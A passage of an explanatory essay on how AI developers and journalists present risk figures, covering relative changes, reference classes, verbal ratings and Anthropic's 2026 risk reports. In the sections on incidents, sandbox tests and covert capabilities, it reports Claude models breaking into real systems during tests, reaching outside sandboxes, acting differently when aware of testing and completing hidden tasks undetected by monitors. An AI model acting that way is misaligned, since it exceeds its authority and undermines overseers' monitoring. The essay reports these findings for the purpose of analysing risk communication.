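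News about AI models often contains relative changes. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of the 1,829 known software flaws in a test, while Claude Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3 per cent. Pogorelec also gives this as a 10.2 per cent relative increase. The difference is 8.3 percentage points, or about 152 more flaws. It is equally correct to say that the newer model missed 44 per cent fewer. A writer could make the improvement look large by choosing the 44 per cent figure, or small by choosing the 8.3 points. Pogorelec helps readers by giving both original percentages, from which they can work out the rest.

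That isn't possible with another figure in the same article. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocked requests with Claude Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and the company considers the safeguards just as robust. As with OpenAI's halved number of flags for GPT-6 Astra, the original number is missing. Readers also need to know how many of the blocked requests were harmless. If nearly all of them were, the product has become more useful without becoming more dangerous, but if many came from attackers, the change deserves more scrutiny.

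### Icon arrays

An icon array is a grid of 100 or 1,000 small symbols, each standing for one person, with the people affected shown in colour. Readers are less likely to overlook the denominator because they can see the rest of the grid.

Hawley, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2008) compared six formats in *The Impact of the Format of Graphical Presentation on Health-Related Knowledge and Treatment Choices*. They asked 2,412 people to choose between two hypothetical treatments, then tested whether they could state the exact numbers and whether they understood which treatment was better. Tables were best for exact numbers but poor for the overall comparison. Icon arrays were adequate for both, especially among less numerate people. Galesic, Garcia-Retamero and Gigerenzer (2009), in *Using Icon Arrays to Communicate Medical Risks*, found that the arrays improved accuracy among people with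 both low and high numeracy, even when the accompanying numbers were already clear. Risks also seemed less serious in icon arrays than in numbers alone, so a company that uses an icon array could reassure its readers more than it meant to.

More elaborate icon arrays can lead to worse decisions. In *Cool but Counterproductive*, Zikmund-Fisher, Dickson and Witteman (2011) asked some participants to fill in an array by clicking and showed others a finished one. Those asked to click were less likely to choose the treatment with the better outcome.

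Designers of AI risk graphics have paid more attention to appeal than to comprehension. *Atlas of AI Risks* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2024) presents an interactive map on which each dot is a possible use of facial recognition. In a study of 140 people, participants found the atlas easier to use, more attractive and more helpful for making up their minds than an existing visualisation. These ratings don't show whether participants understood the risks, and the dots could easily mislead them. Because 76 of the 138 uses on the map are rated "high" or "unacceptable" risk, a reader might conclude that facial recognition has a 55 per cent chance of causing harm. But the proportion depends only on the list of uses, which a language model generated.

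Icon arrays quickly become impractical as events get rarer. Showing a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 10,000 symbols, only one of them coloured, and few screens can display that many legibly.

### Thirty per cent of what?

A percentage is a share of something, and readers who don't know what it is a share of will guess. For *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what such a forecast means. Forecasters mean that it rains on 3 in 10 of the days for which they make this forecast. A majority chose this meaning only in New York. In all four European cities, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30 per cent of the time, followed by rain in 30 per cent of the area.

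These people understood the number itself but disagreed about its reference class. Joslyn, Nadav-Greenberg and Nichols (2009), in *Probability of Precipitation*, found that people made fewer such mistakes when the forecast also showed the chance of no rain.

The rate of AI incidents can depend heavily on the reference class. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have had internet access, a rate of about 1 in 47,000. It found the fourth in another set of transcripts, then widened the search to about 481 million and found no others as serious. Four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million, which is about 2,500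 times lower.

The wider search is evidence that Anthropic hasn't overlooked many similar incidents. But most of the added transcripts came from other kinds of work, including non-cyber evaluations and training, in which a break-in may have been very unlikely or impossible. Including them lowers the incident rate without making cybersecurity tests safer. An official deciding whether to allow such tests needs to know how many of them gave the model an open connection and a reason to attack.

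Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a much clearer reference class. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. That is 21 per cent, but with so few runs the 95 per cent confidence interval extends from about 11 to 35 per cent. An official can see exactly where this figure came from, though it should not be applied to ordinary conversations.

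### A worked example: Claude Mythos 5.2 and the sandbox

An AI agent often works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks it can reach. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tested whether the model would reach outside deliberately weakened sandboxes to use credentials or files. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it did so in 3.1 per cent of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. This is a relative reduction of (39 − 3.1) ÷ 39, or about 92 per cent.

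The impressions in the last column are predictions from the medical experiments, not test results.

| Version | Possible wording | What a reader may think |
|---|---|---|
| Relative change | "Use of material from outside the sandbox fell by 92 per cent" | The problem is almost solved, though the starting and remaining levels are unknown |
| Success frame | "The model kept to the sandbox's contents in 96.9 per cent of scenarios, up from 61 per cent" | The model is reliable, and the earlier one was mostly reliable too |
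| Frequencies | "31 in 1,000, down from 390 in 1,000" | The model has improved greatly but still fails, perhaps in 31 of every 1,000 ordinary tasks |
| Frequencies with reference class | "In a test with deliberately weakened sandboxes, the model used outside material in about 31 of every 1,000 scenarios, down from 390. The rate in ordinary use may be very different" | The model has improved greatly under difficult conditions, and its ordinary failure rate is unknown |

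The relative reduction would also be 92 per cent if the rate had fallen from 0.39 to 0.031 per cent, but the remaining rate would be a hundredth as high. The last version is the longest, but only it gives both the remaining rate and the conditions. If a headline has no room for it, "31 in 1,000 test scenarios" would at least keep readers from applying the figure to their own chats.

What the testers counted also matters. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, describe a separate Anthropic test that gives the model a routine task and puts something useful just outside a weakened sandbox. As 杨 (2026) explains to Chinese readers in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, the company distinguishes between reaching outside, using what is there, and using it without any reasonable authorisation. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside in 21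 to 32 per cent of Siren scenarios but committed the third and most serious act in only 0.6 to 1.6 per cent. A critic could accurately report "up to a third" and the company "under 2 per cent". The first figure is more relevant to securing a sandbox, because any reach outside exposes a weakness, and the second to judging whether the model respects limits on its authority.

Siren also produced an impressive relative figure for a remedy. O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that simple measures reduce how often models reach outside by "up to 96%". According to Faisal, describing the sandbox and its rules to the model lowered the rate by 68% to 96%, depending on the model. The 96% is therefore the best result, and a business running a different model might see a much smaller reduction.

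Test scenarios also may not predict real use, because a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2 transcripts from another set of tests, and 35 per cent of Mythos 5.1 transcripts, Anthropic's reviewers linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. cheema objects that the company hardly estimates whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers don't know in which direction to adjust the test results.

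### Three calculations

Simple arithmetic can turn a rate into information relevant to a reader's decision. The numbers in the next examples are hypothetical unless a source is named.

To get the expected number of events, multiply the rate by the number of occasions. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 100,000 conversations and people hold 50 million conversations with it a day, then:

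50,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 500 dangerous answers a day

A person who has ten conversations a day would encounter one about every 27 years. Both figures are correct, but the second is more useful to a user deciding whether to keep using the chatbot, and the first to a regulator deciding whether to act.

One could apply this to a rate in the September system card for Fable and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports that certain unwanted actions, aimed at completing the user's task, occurred in "fewer than 0.01%" of monitored completions. At 10 million completions a day, that would allow up to 1,000 such actions daily. A completion is a single output from the model, and one conversation or task can involve many, so it would be a mistake to multiply this rate by the number of conversations. The card gives only an upper limit, so the true number could be far lower.

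The second calculation gives the chance that something happens at least once. Suppose an AI agent deletes a file it should have kept in 1 of every 1,000 tasks. The chance that one task goes well is 0.999, and the chance that two in a row do is 0.999 × 0.999. For n tasks and a failure rate of p, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a file on each task, an office that gives it 250 tasks a year has a 22 per cent chance of losing at least one file. With 1,000 tasks, the chance is 63 per cent, not the 100 per cent that multiplying 1,000 by 1 in 1,000 would give.

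Showing people the accumulated risk can change what they intend to do. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) told some people the chance of death or serious injury on a single car trip, which is tiny. They told others the chance over a lifetime of driving, about 1 in 100 for death and 1 in 3 for a disabling injury. Of those who saw the lifetime figures, 39 per cent expected to use seat belts more, compared with 10 per cent of those who saw the single-trip figures. The researchers measured only intentions, and people may not have acted on them.

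The formula assumes that every task has the same chance of failure and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. These assumptions can easily be wrong for AI agents, because one faulty setting may cause the same error repeatedly. Suppose that only 1 office in 100 has the faulty setting, and that the agent there deletes a file in 1 of every 10 tasks. The average is still 1 in 1,000, but about 1 per cent of offices lose a file within 250 tasks, instead of 22 per cent, and those offices lose about 25 files each. If a developer publishes only the average, readers can't tell which of these patterns to expect.

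The third calculation applies when testing finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still give a clean result at least 5 per cent of the time is the value of p that makes this chance equal to 0.05. For large n, that rate is close to 3 ÷ n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. A developer that runs 300 tests without a failure can therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 1 per cent. At a million uses a day, a 1 per cent rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. To rule out a rate above 1 in a million with the same confidence, the developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

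In the Siren results, Faisal reports, misaligned use fell to zero in five of the six models when three safeguards were combined. If each model faced all 1,700 or so scenarios, the rule gives an upper limit of about 0.18 per cent, or 1 in 570. That limit is optimistic, because the scenarios are combinations built from only 26 sandbox environments. In the extreme case, all the scenarios in an environment would succeed or fail together, so Anthropic would have run just 26 independent tests and the upper limit would be about 11 per cent. The truth is probably much nearer the lower figure, but a bare "0%" doesn't show readers that there is a range.

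### Catastrophes without a record

Arguably, none of this helps with the gravest risks, because no AI system has caused a global catastrophe and so there is nothing to count. The rule of three is useless here because it is inaccurate for small numbers, but the exact calculation shows that four years without a catastrophe, roughly the time since ChatGPT's release, would be compatible with a yearly chance as high as 53 per cent. This doesn't mean the chance is anywhere near that high, only that the record is too short to settle the matter. The technology has also changed so much in those years that they hardly form a single reference class.

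Engineers have combined the failure rates of parts to try to calculate the chance of disasters that have not happened. Norman Rasmussen's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island. AI developers are in a weaker position than Rasmussen because they can't list a model's parts and look up how often each one fails.

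Most developers describe these risks in words instead of numbers. In its August risk report, Anthropic argues that unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" and that, if it existed, catastrophic harm would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Mowshowitz complains that such assessments are "ultimately a function of vibes", although he thinks that most of the resulting decisions are good. A single figure for the chance of catastrophe would therefore look more solid than it is, but a developer may still have numbers it can honestly give.

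Test results are one kind, provided readers learn what the developer tested. The 31 in 1,000 for the weakened sandbox is evidence about one step toward a catastrophe, not the probability of one. It also helps if the developer states in advance what result would change its conclusion.

Developers can also use expert estimates, if they give the range and the exact question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. When asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median researcher answered 5 per cent. Other researchers were asked for the probability of the same outcome happening because humans couldn't control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent. The second event is a special case of the first and can't be more likely, so at least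 one of the figures partly reflects how the question was worded.

Estimates from the public depend even more on the format. In work that accompanied *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. People who answered in per cent gave a median of 5 per cent, while those who answered in odds, after seeing the odds of other rare events, gave about 1 in 15 million. Neither figure is a sound basis for policy. A journalist who reports any such estimate should say who gave it and how the question was asked.

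A developer can publish its assumptions and calculate the risk that follows from them. As an invented example, suppose that between 10 and 1,000 people a year seriously try to use a model for a biological attack, that the safeguards fail to stop between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of them, and that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of those who get through succeed. Multiplying the low ends gives one successful attack every 10,000 years, and multiplying the high ends gives one every year. That range is too wide for a legislator to judge how worried to be, but she can see which assumption adds the most uncertainty. In this example it is the number of attackers, because its high end is 100 times its low end, while the other two ranges each cover a factor of 10. She could then ask the intelligence services about attackers before asking the company for another benchmark.

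## Experiments on risk words, risk levels and stated uncertainty

When developers don't give a number for a risk, they usually use a verbal term such as "very low" or "unlikely", which the writer and the reader may take to mean very different numbers. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, described a case in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). He and his colleagues had written that an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked what odds they meant, and Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour, much higher than the official had assumed. Kent then asked his colleagues the same question, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, although they had all approved the sentence.

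### What readers take a word to mean

Some of the largest experiments on such words use sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The IPCC defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90 per cent and "very unlikely" as at most 10 per cent. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 people what probabilities they thought 13 IPCC sentences conveyed. Their answers varied widely and were generally closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Many readers misunderstood the terms even when they had the IPCC's table of definitions. They understood them better when the sentence included the numerical range beside the term.

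Budescu, Por and colleagues found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages (*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, 2014). When a numerical range appeared beside the word, readers distinguished the terms more clearly and speakers of different languages agreed more closely, though many answers still fell outside the official ranges. An earlier American study, *Effective Communication of Uncertainty in the IPCC Reports* (2012), found that people's interpretations depended partly on their politics and their beliefs about climate change, but the benefit of adding numbers did not depend on either. That finding may become useful for communicating AI risks if liberals and conservatives continue to diverge in how much they worry about AI.

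People can greatly overestimate the chance of a rare harm when it is described in words. *Comparison of Two Methods of Presenting Risk Information to Patients About the Side Effects of Medicines* (Knapp, Raynor and Berry, 2004) describes an experiment in which some patients read in words how often a drug caused a side effect and others read it in numbers. Pancreatitis, a dangerous inflammation, affected about 0.04 per cent of people who took the drug. Patients who read that it was "rare" estimated their chance at 18 per cent on average, while those who saw the number estimated 2.1 per cent.

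Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, found that people assigned a higher probability to the same risk word when it described a worse outcome. If this result and the previous one both hold for AI, readers may take "very low risk of catastrophe" to mean a much higher probability than the developer intends.

Official scales also differ from one another. "Very unlikely" means up to 10 per cent to the IPCC but 5 to 20 per cent to American intelligence analysts, whose scale appears in *Intelligence Community Directive 203* (2015). In European medicine leaflets, "very rare" means less than 0.01 per cent, a thousandth of the IPCC's upper limit for "very unlikely". Since there is no standard meaning to rely on, a developer has to choose one and print it wherever the word matters, because a definition in an appendix will help few readers.

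### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Developers might avoid stating their uncertainty for fear of seeming incompetent. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this concern with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some saw only the figure, others saw a numerical range around it, and others read a vague statement that the true figure might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, mostly when the wording was vague.

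Later research suggests that the effect depends on what is uncertain. In *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (2020), Gustafson and Rice found that error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none, whereas disagreement among experts tended to have negative ones. In *The Effects of Communicating Scientific Uncertainty on Trust and Decision Making in a Public Health Context* (2022), Schneider, Freeman and colleagues told some of their 6,489 participants how good the evidence behind a claim was. Those told it was weak or of uncertain quality trusted and relied on the claim less. Those told it was strong responded much like those told nothing about its quality.

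People should rely less on weak evidence, so that loss of trust is not a failure of communication. It is more troubling that people seem to assume the evidence is good unless someone tells them otherwise. A developer that rates a risk "low" without saying how good its evidence is may therefore get more trust than it has earned.

People can also find a message more trustworthy but less persuasive. *Transparent Communication of Evidence Does Not Undermine Public Trust in Evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that disclosed risks and uncertainties. Readers found the balanced message on nuclear power more trustworthy, but the persuasive one left them more supportive of it. A company that judged its messages by public support might choose the less trusted version.

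These experiments involved scientific evidence and public statistics, and none tested an AI company writing about its own product. Still, the findings support giving a range rather than just saying that much remains uncertain. Anthropic used the vaguer form in February 2026 when it rated one weapons risk "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

### How Anthropic's ratings changed in 2026

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk from misaligned models as "very low, but not fully negligible". In its first full risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons "low" and the other three risks some form of "very low". By September, it had replaced "very low" with "low" in all three ratings.

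| Risk | Rating in February 2026 | Later assessment | What Anthropic cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings (called "sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low | More uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before | Its most concrete tests had become too easy, and there were early signs of possible acceleration |
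| Help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low, including for February in hindsight | A gap in its safeguards, which made other unknown gaps more likely |

The gap in the last row was in the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, but still revised its February rating. METR, an outside reviewer, had already questioned the February rating for automated research in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which did not find the conclusion adequately supported.

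Anthropic (2026) says on its policy changes page that risk reports "quantify risk", but these ratings are words, and the February executive summary gives no ranges for them. Directly below the table of ratings, Anthropic also uses "low", one of the ratings, to describe all four risks.

Anthropic gave readers more help in the chapter on sabotage. It would consider serious sabotage "very unlikely" if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed the models' work, and "highly plausible" if models worked like senior technical staff with very little oversight. It also gave an example of the severity it had in mind, an increase of at least 50 per cent in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. But these examples don't show where "very low" ends and "low" begins.

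In August, Anthropic added a section of definitions. Mowshowitz welcomes it in *Anthropic Risk Report* and goes through the terms. His list includes "severe", "known" and "unmitigated", but not "low" or "very low".

Anthropic's September system card added, about the change to the misalignment rating, that the company had believed its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation". The new information from incidents in cybersecurity tests changed Anthropic's trust in its argument more than it changed the argument's conclusion.

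It can be reasonable to raise a risk rating for this reason. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if a developer's safety argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it is flawed. If the developer is 95 per cent sure of the argument, the overall chance is:

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0006, or about 1 in 1,700

If the developer's confidence in its argument falls to 80 per cent, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 480, even though the argument hasn't changed. A reader who sees only the word "low" can't tell whether the developer has found its models more dangerous or become less sure of its reasoning. The developer may need stronger safeguards if its models are more dangerous, but if it doubts its reasoning, it first needs better tests and outside review.

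Mowshowitz agrees with the overall risk rating of "low" and points out that "very low" would have been hard to justify, because one of Anthropic's eight claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low", and the overall risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its parts.

The word has also stayed the same when the assessed risk rose. In April, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "Very low, but higher than" for earlier models, and in June it made a similar comparison for Claude Sonnet 5. In September, Mythos 5.1 became the first model to outperform Mythos Preview on tests of covert capabilities, the skills a model would need to evade oversight. In one setting, it completed hidden tasks undetected 22 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for Mythos Preview against an older monitor, but in another setting its rate was only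 13.9 per cent. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at undermining Anthropic's current oversight, partly because the company now used a stronger monitor, and kept the rating at "low".

Because so few risk words are in use, a small error can also hide a change in the stated risk level. The June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 originally gave the alignment risk as "low" in its summary, and Anthropic corrected this to "very low" 16 days later. Anyone who had read only the first version would have seen "low" in both June and August and missed the increase.

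News reports shorten the explanation further. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) correctly reports the move from "very low" to "low" and mentions the incidents. "Risks rising" summarizes the ratings fairly, but a reader could easily conclude that the models had become more dangerous.

### What goes into one "low"

In the August report, risk means expected harm. According to a LessWrong post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, Anthropic divides misalignment into three types. For each, it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do and how much of that harm would get past the company's defences. The table is based on the post's reading of Anthropic's argument.

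| Type of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm if it occurs | Share of harm not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and present in many situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and limited to particular situations | Low when combined with harm | Low when combined with likelihood | Low |

The overall rating of "low" therefore includes a type of misalignment that is highly likely, because Anthropic has already observed it. Anthropic claims that the misbehaviour it knows of is unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe, so a reader who took "low" to mean that misbehaviour was rare would be wrong.

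Probabilities expressed in words are also hard to multiply. Anthropic calls the second type of misalignment "very unlikely" and says its harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If "very unlikely" means at most 10 per cent, as it does for the IPCC, and "somewhat likely" means 60 per cent, the chance that such misalignment exists and is not mitigated is up to 0.1 × 0.4, or 1 in 25. If "very unlikely" means the same as "very rare" in a medicine leaflet (less than 1 in 10,000), the chance is less than 1 in 25,000. Both calculations fit the wording, but few people would call a 1 in 25 chance "very low".

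Much of the argument also depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If they had such capabilities, Anthropic's failure to observe severe misalignment would be much weaker evidence that there was none. Mowshowitz doubts that the company would notice such misalignment, since it found the break-ins only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Knowing that the argument depends on this claim lets readers see why the incidents lowered Anthropic's confidence, which they couldn't learn from the word "low" alone.

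### Capability levels are not levels of residual risk

Developers also assign models to capability levels, which can sound like ratings of remaining risk. OpenAI describes its levels in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google describes its "critical capability levels" in the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). Anthropic uses thresholds, including CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons.

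| Developer | Level | What a model at this level could do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous |
| OpenAI | Critical | Open new routes to severe harm that did not exist before |
| Google | Critical capability level | Pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took measures against it |
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to produce and use a known kind of weapon |
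| Anthropic | CB-2 | Replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon |

All these levels describe what a model could do without adequate safeguards. A developer uses them to decide which safeguards the model needs, and the remaining risk depends on how well those safeguards work.

In its September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cautiously treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities. It listed its protections, including classifiers, access controls and security against theft of the model, and judged the remaining risk "low, but still not negligible". Someone who read only the final rating might not realise how much that rating depends on the protections.

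Safeguards also make a large difference in cybersecurity. With them off, Mythos 5.1 produced working attacks on the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials. On most interfaces, requests that Fable 5.1's classifiers flag go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore considers Fable 5.1's performance on cyber tasks nearly identical to Opus 4.8's, unless someone gets past the classifiers.

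A risk can also be "low" for different reasons. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research low because Mythos 5.1 was not capable enough to replace its researchers, but rated the risk from known kinds of weapons low because of safeguards. A more capable successor could undermine the first rating, and a good jailbreak could undermine the second, so an official needs to know the reason for a rating to know which of these to watch for.

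Developers' language can add to the confusion. Anthropic calls its two levels for hacking skill "risk tiers" and says Mythos 5.1 falls within "the lower category of risk", although the tiers describe what a model can do. Developers also change their definitions. In February, a model crossed Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapons if it could significantly help people such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts. By September, it had to be able to replace scarce experts. Mowshowitz considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries that it leaves out other routes to a weapon. A journalist who reports that a model "did not cross the threshold" should therefore check which version the company used.

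No published experiment appears to have tested how lay readers interpret these levels. As a rough comparison, Morgan, Haegeli and colleagues (2023) found in *A User Perspective on the Avalanche Danger Scale* that many users thought the danger rose by equal steps from one level to the next, whereas forecasters intend it to rise much more steeply. Readers might similarly see "Critical" as only one step worse than "High". They might also mistake the capability level for the remaining risk. A developer could test for this by showing two groups the same level, one with strong safeguards and one with weak, and checking whether they give similar answers when asked how much danger remains.

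### One rating in four parts

The IPCC uses separate scales for the likelihood of an outcome and for its confidence in a finding. *Intelligence Community Directive 203* forbids American analysts to combine a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. For AI, the same principle would mean splitting a single rating into several statements.

In September, Anthropic wrote that the "risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment of our models remains low". The version below is an illustration, not Anthropic's position. Its probabilities and conditions for changing the rating are invented, but its statements about severity and confidence draw on Anthropic's publications.

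| Part | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | "We think it very unlikely (between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100) that one of our current models will cause this kind of harm in the next year." |
| Severity | "The harm might not be visible at first, but it could make a later global catastrophe at least 50 per cent more likely, and we might be unable to undo it." |
| Confidence | "We have moderate confidence in this estimate, less than in February. Our models broke into real systems during tests, and we found out only when we searched old records." |
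| What would change the rating | "We would raise it if we found another serious incident that our monitoring had missed, or if a model became much better at hiding its actions. We would lower it if outside testers repeatedly failed to get harmful actions past our monitoring." |

In this format, the statement about confidence would have changed the most in August, and a reporter could have written that Anthropic was less sure its models were safe. The last part also gives an official something to check when the next report comes out.

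The four-part format is longer, and nobody has tested whether readers would understand it better. A fair test would show people two successive ratings, changing only the likelihood for some and only the confidence for others, and then ask them what changed. Readers of the four-part version should answer correctly more often than readers who saw "very low" change to "low".

### Do numbers suggest false precision?

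Critics could object that any number for such a catastrophe, including the range in the illustration, suggests false precision. Journalists might repeat a figure of 0.3 per cent without the caveats, and a company might choose a flattering number that no one could disprove.

This is a good argument against a single exact figure, but a weaker one against a range. A verbal assessment is no more precise, and readers can't see how imprecise it is. Colleagues thinking of 1 in 20 and 1 in 20,000 can both approve "very low", as Kent's colleagues approved "serious possibility". If the company asked each of them for a number before publication, it would discover the disagreement, even if it then published only the range.

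Rough numbers can also contain real information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts of world events. Rounding the forecasts into a few broad categories, like those of a verbal scale, made them less accurate. However, the researchers could check these forecasts against what happened, which isn't possible for a catastrophe that has never occurred. The study shows that replacing numbers with words can lose useful information, but it doesn't show that AI developers' risk estimates contain much of it.

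Developers may also worry about looking foolish if an event they called "unlikely" happens. *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2019) found that forecasters lost the least credibility after such an event when they had given a number, either a single figure or a range.

In *At Home on the Range?*, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) found that people disagree about which values within a range are most likely, and that adding a best estimate makes a central value seem more likely. A developer that has a best estimate should therefore give it along with the range. If it has none, it could write, "We cannot say which part of this range is most likely." If its experts can't agree on a range, it should report that disagreement instead of calling the risk "low".

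## Experiments on disclaimers and warnings inside AI products

Few people will ever read a risk report, but anyone who uses a chatbot is likely to see a disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes." Users must immediately decide whether to rely on the answer above it, but the disclaimer gives no rating, range or probability. Researchers have recently begun to test whether such notices affect that decision, and whether longer or more specific warnings work better.

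### What users already know, and which wording they like

Most Americans already know that AI makes mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people by researchers at Google and the research arm of the Ad Council, an American non-profit that produces public-service advertising. Seventy per cent thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2 per cent thought it never does. AI users and non-users were about equally aware of this, so a notice that only mentions mistakes gives most readers no new information.

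Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking AI's output, 75 per cent said they check it at least sometimes, including 13 per cent who said they always do. Some checked because they had received references that didn't exist, and others because they feared looking foolish at work. Those who rarely or never checked said that their tasks were unimportant, that they trusted the tool, or that checking defeated the purpose of using it. A few had stopped checking after a run of good answers.

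These are self-reports, and people may overstate how often they check. About 11 per cent said they check when an answer looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. They can catch absurd answers this way, but they miss wrong answers that seem plausible, which are more likely to deceive them.

Kelley and colleagues also showed respondents sample messages and asked them to highlight the words they found helpful or unhelpful. People liked instructions such as "double-check for accuracy" and disliked general statements that AI makes mistakes. Some wanted to know how to check quickly, how often AI is wrong and which kinds of answer are less reliable. Kelley and colleagues therefore recommend replacing vague, repeated warnings with clear advice on checking.

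The recommendation is sensible, but the survey measured only which wording people liked. Nobody had to use an AI answer after reading a message, so the survey can't show that "double-check for accuracy" leads to more checking than "AI can make mistakes". Respondents also liked reading that AI is "constantly improving" and that its makers do "rigorous testing", and the researchers recommend telling users about both. Neither phrase helps users decide whether a particular answer is right. Developers who chose wording by its popularity might end up with notices that mostly reassure users.

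### Risk cards compared with a one-line disclaimer

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of a fuller warning, reported in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other four first read a series of cards. Each card named and briefly explained a risk, gave an example of a health conversation that went wrong, and explained what was wrong with the answer.

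Two groups read cards about the general risks of language models, and two read cards about risks specific to health. Within each pair, one group also read cards about how language models produce these risks, for example by generating text from probabilities. This comparison tested an idea from the mental models approach, that people judge a hazard better when they understand how it arises.

All five groups then viewed the same five health conversations, which contained real ChatGPT answers. Afterwards they rated 11 statements about their trust in AI for health information and said how confident they were in deciding when to use it.

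| Comparison | Effect on trust (d) | Effect on confidence in deciding when to rely on AI (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Any cards, compared with the disclaimer alone | −0.45 | −0.14, not significant |
| Health-specific cards, compared with general cards | −0.26 | 0.06, not significant |
| Cards with an explanation of mechanisms, compared with cards without | −0.21, not significant | −0.06, not significant |

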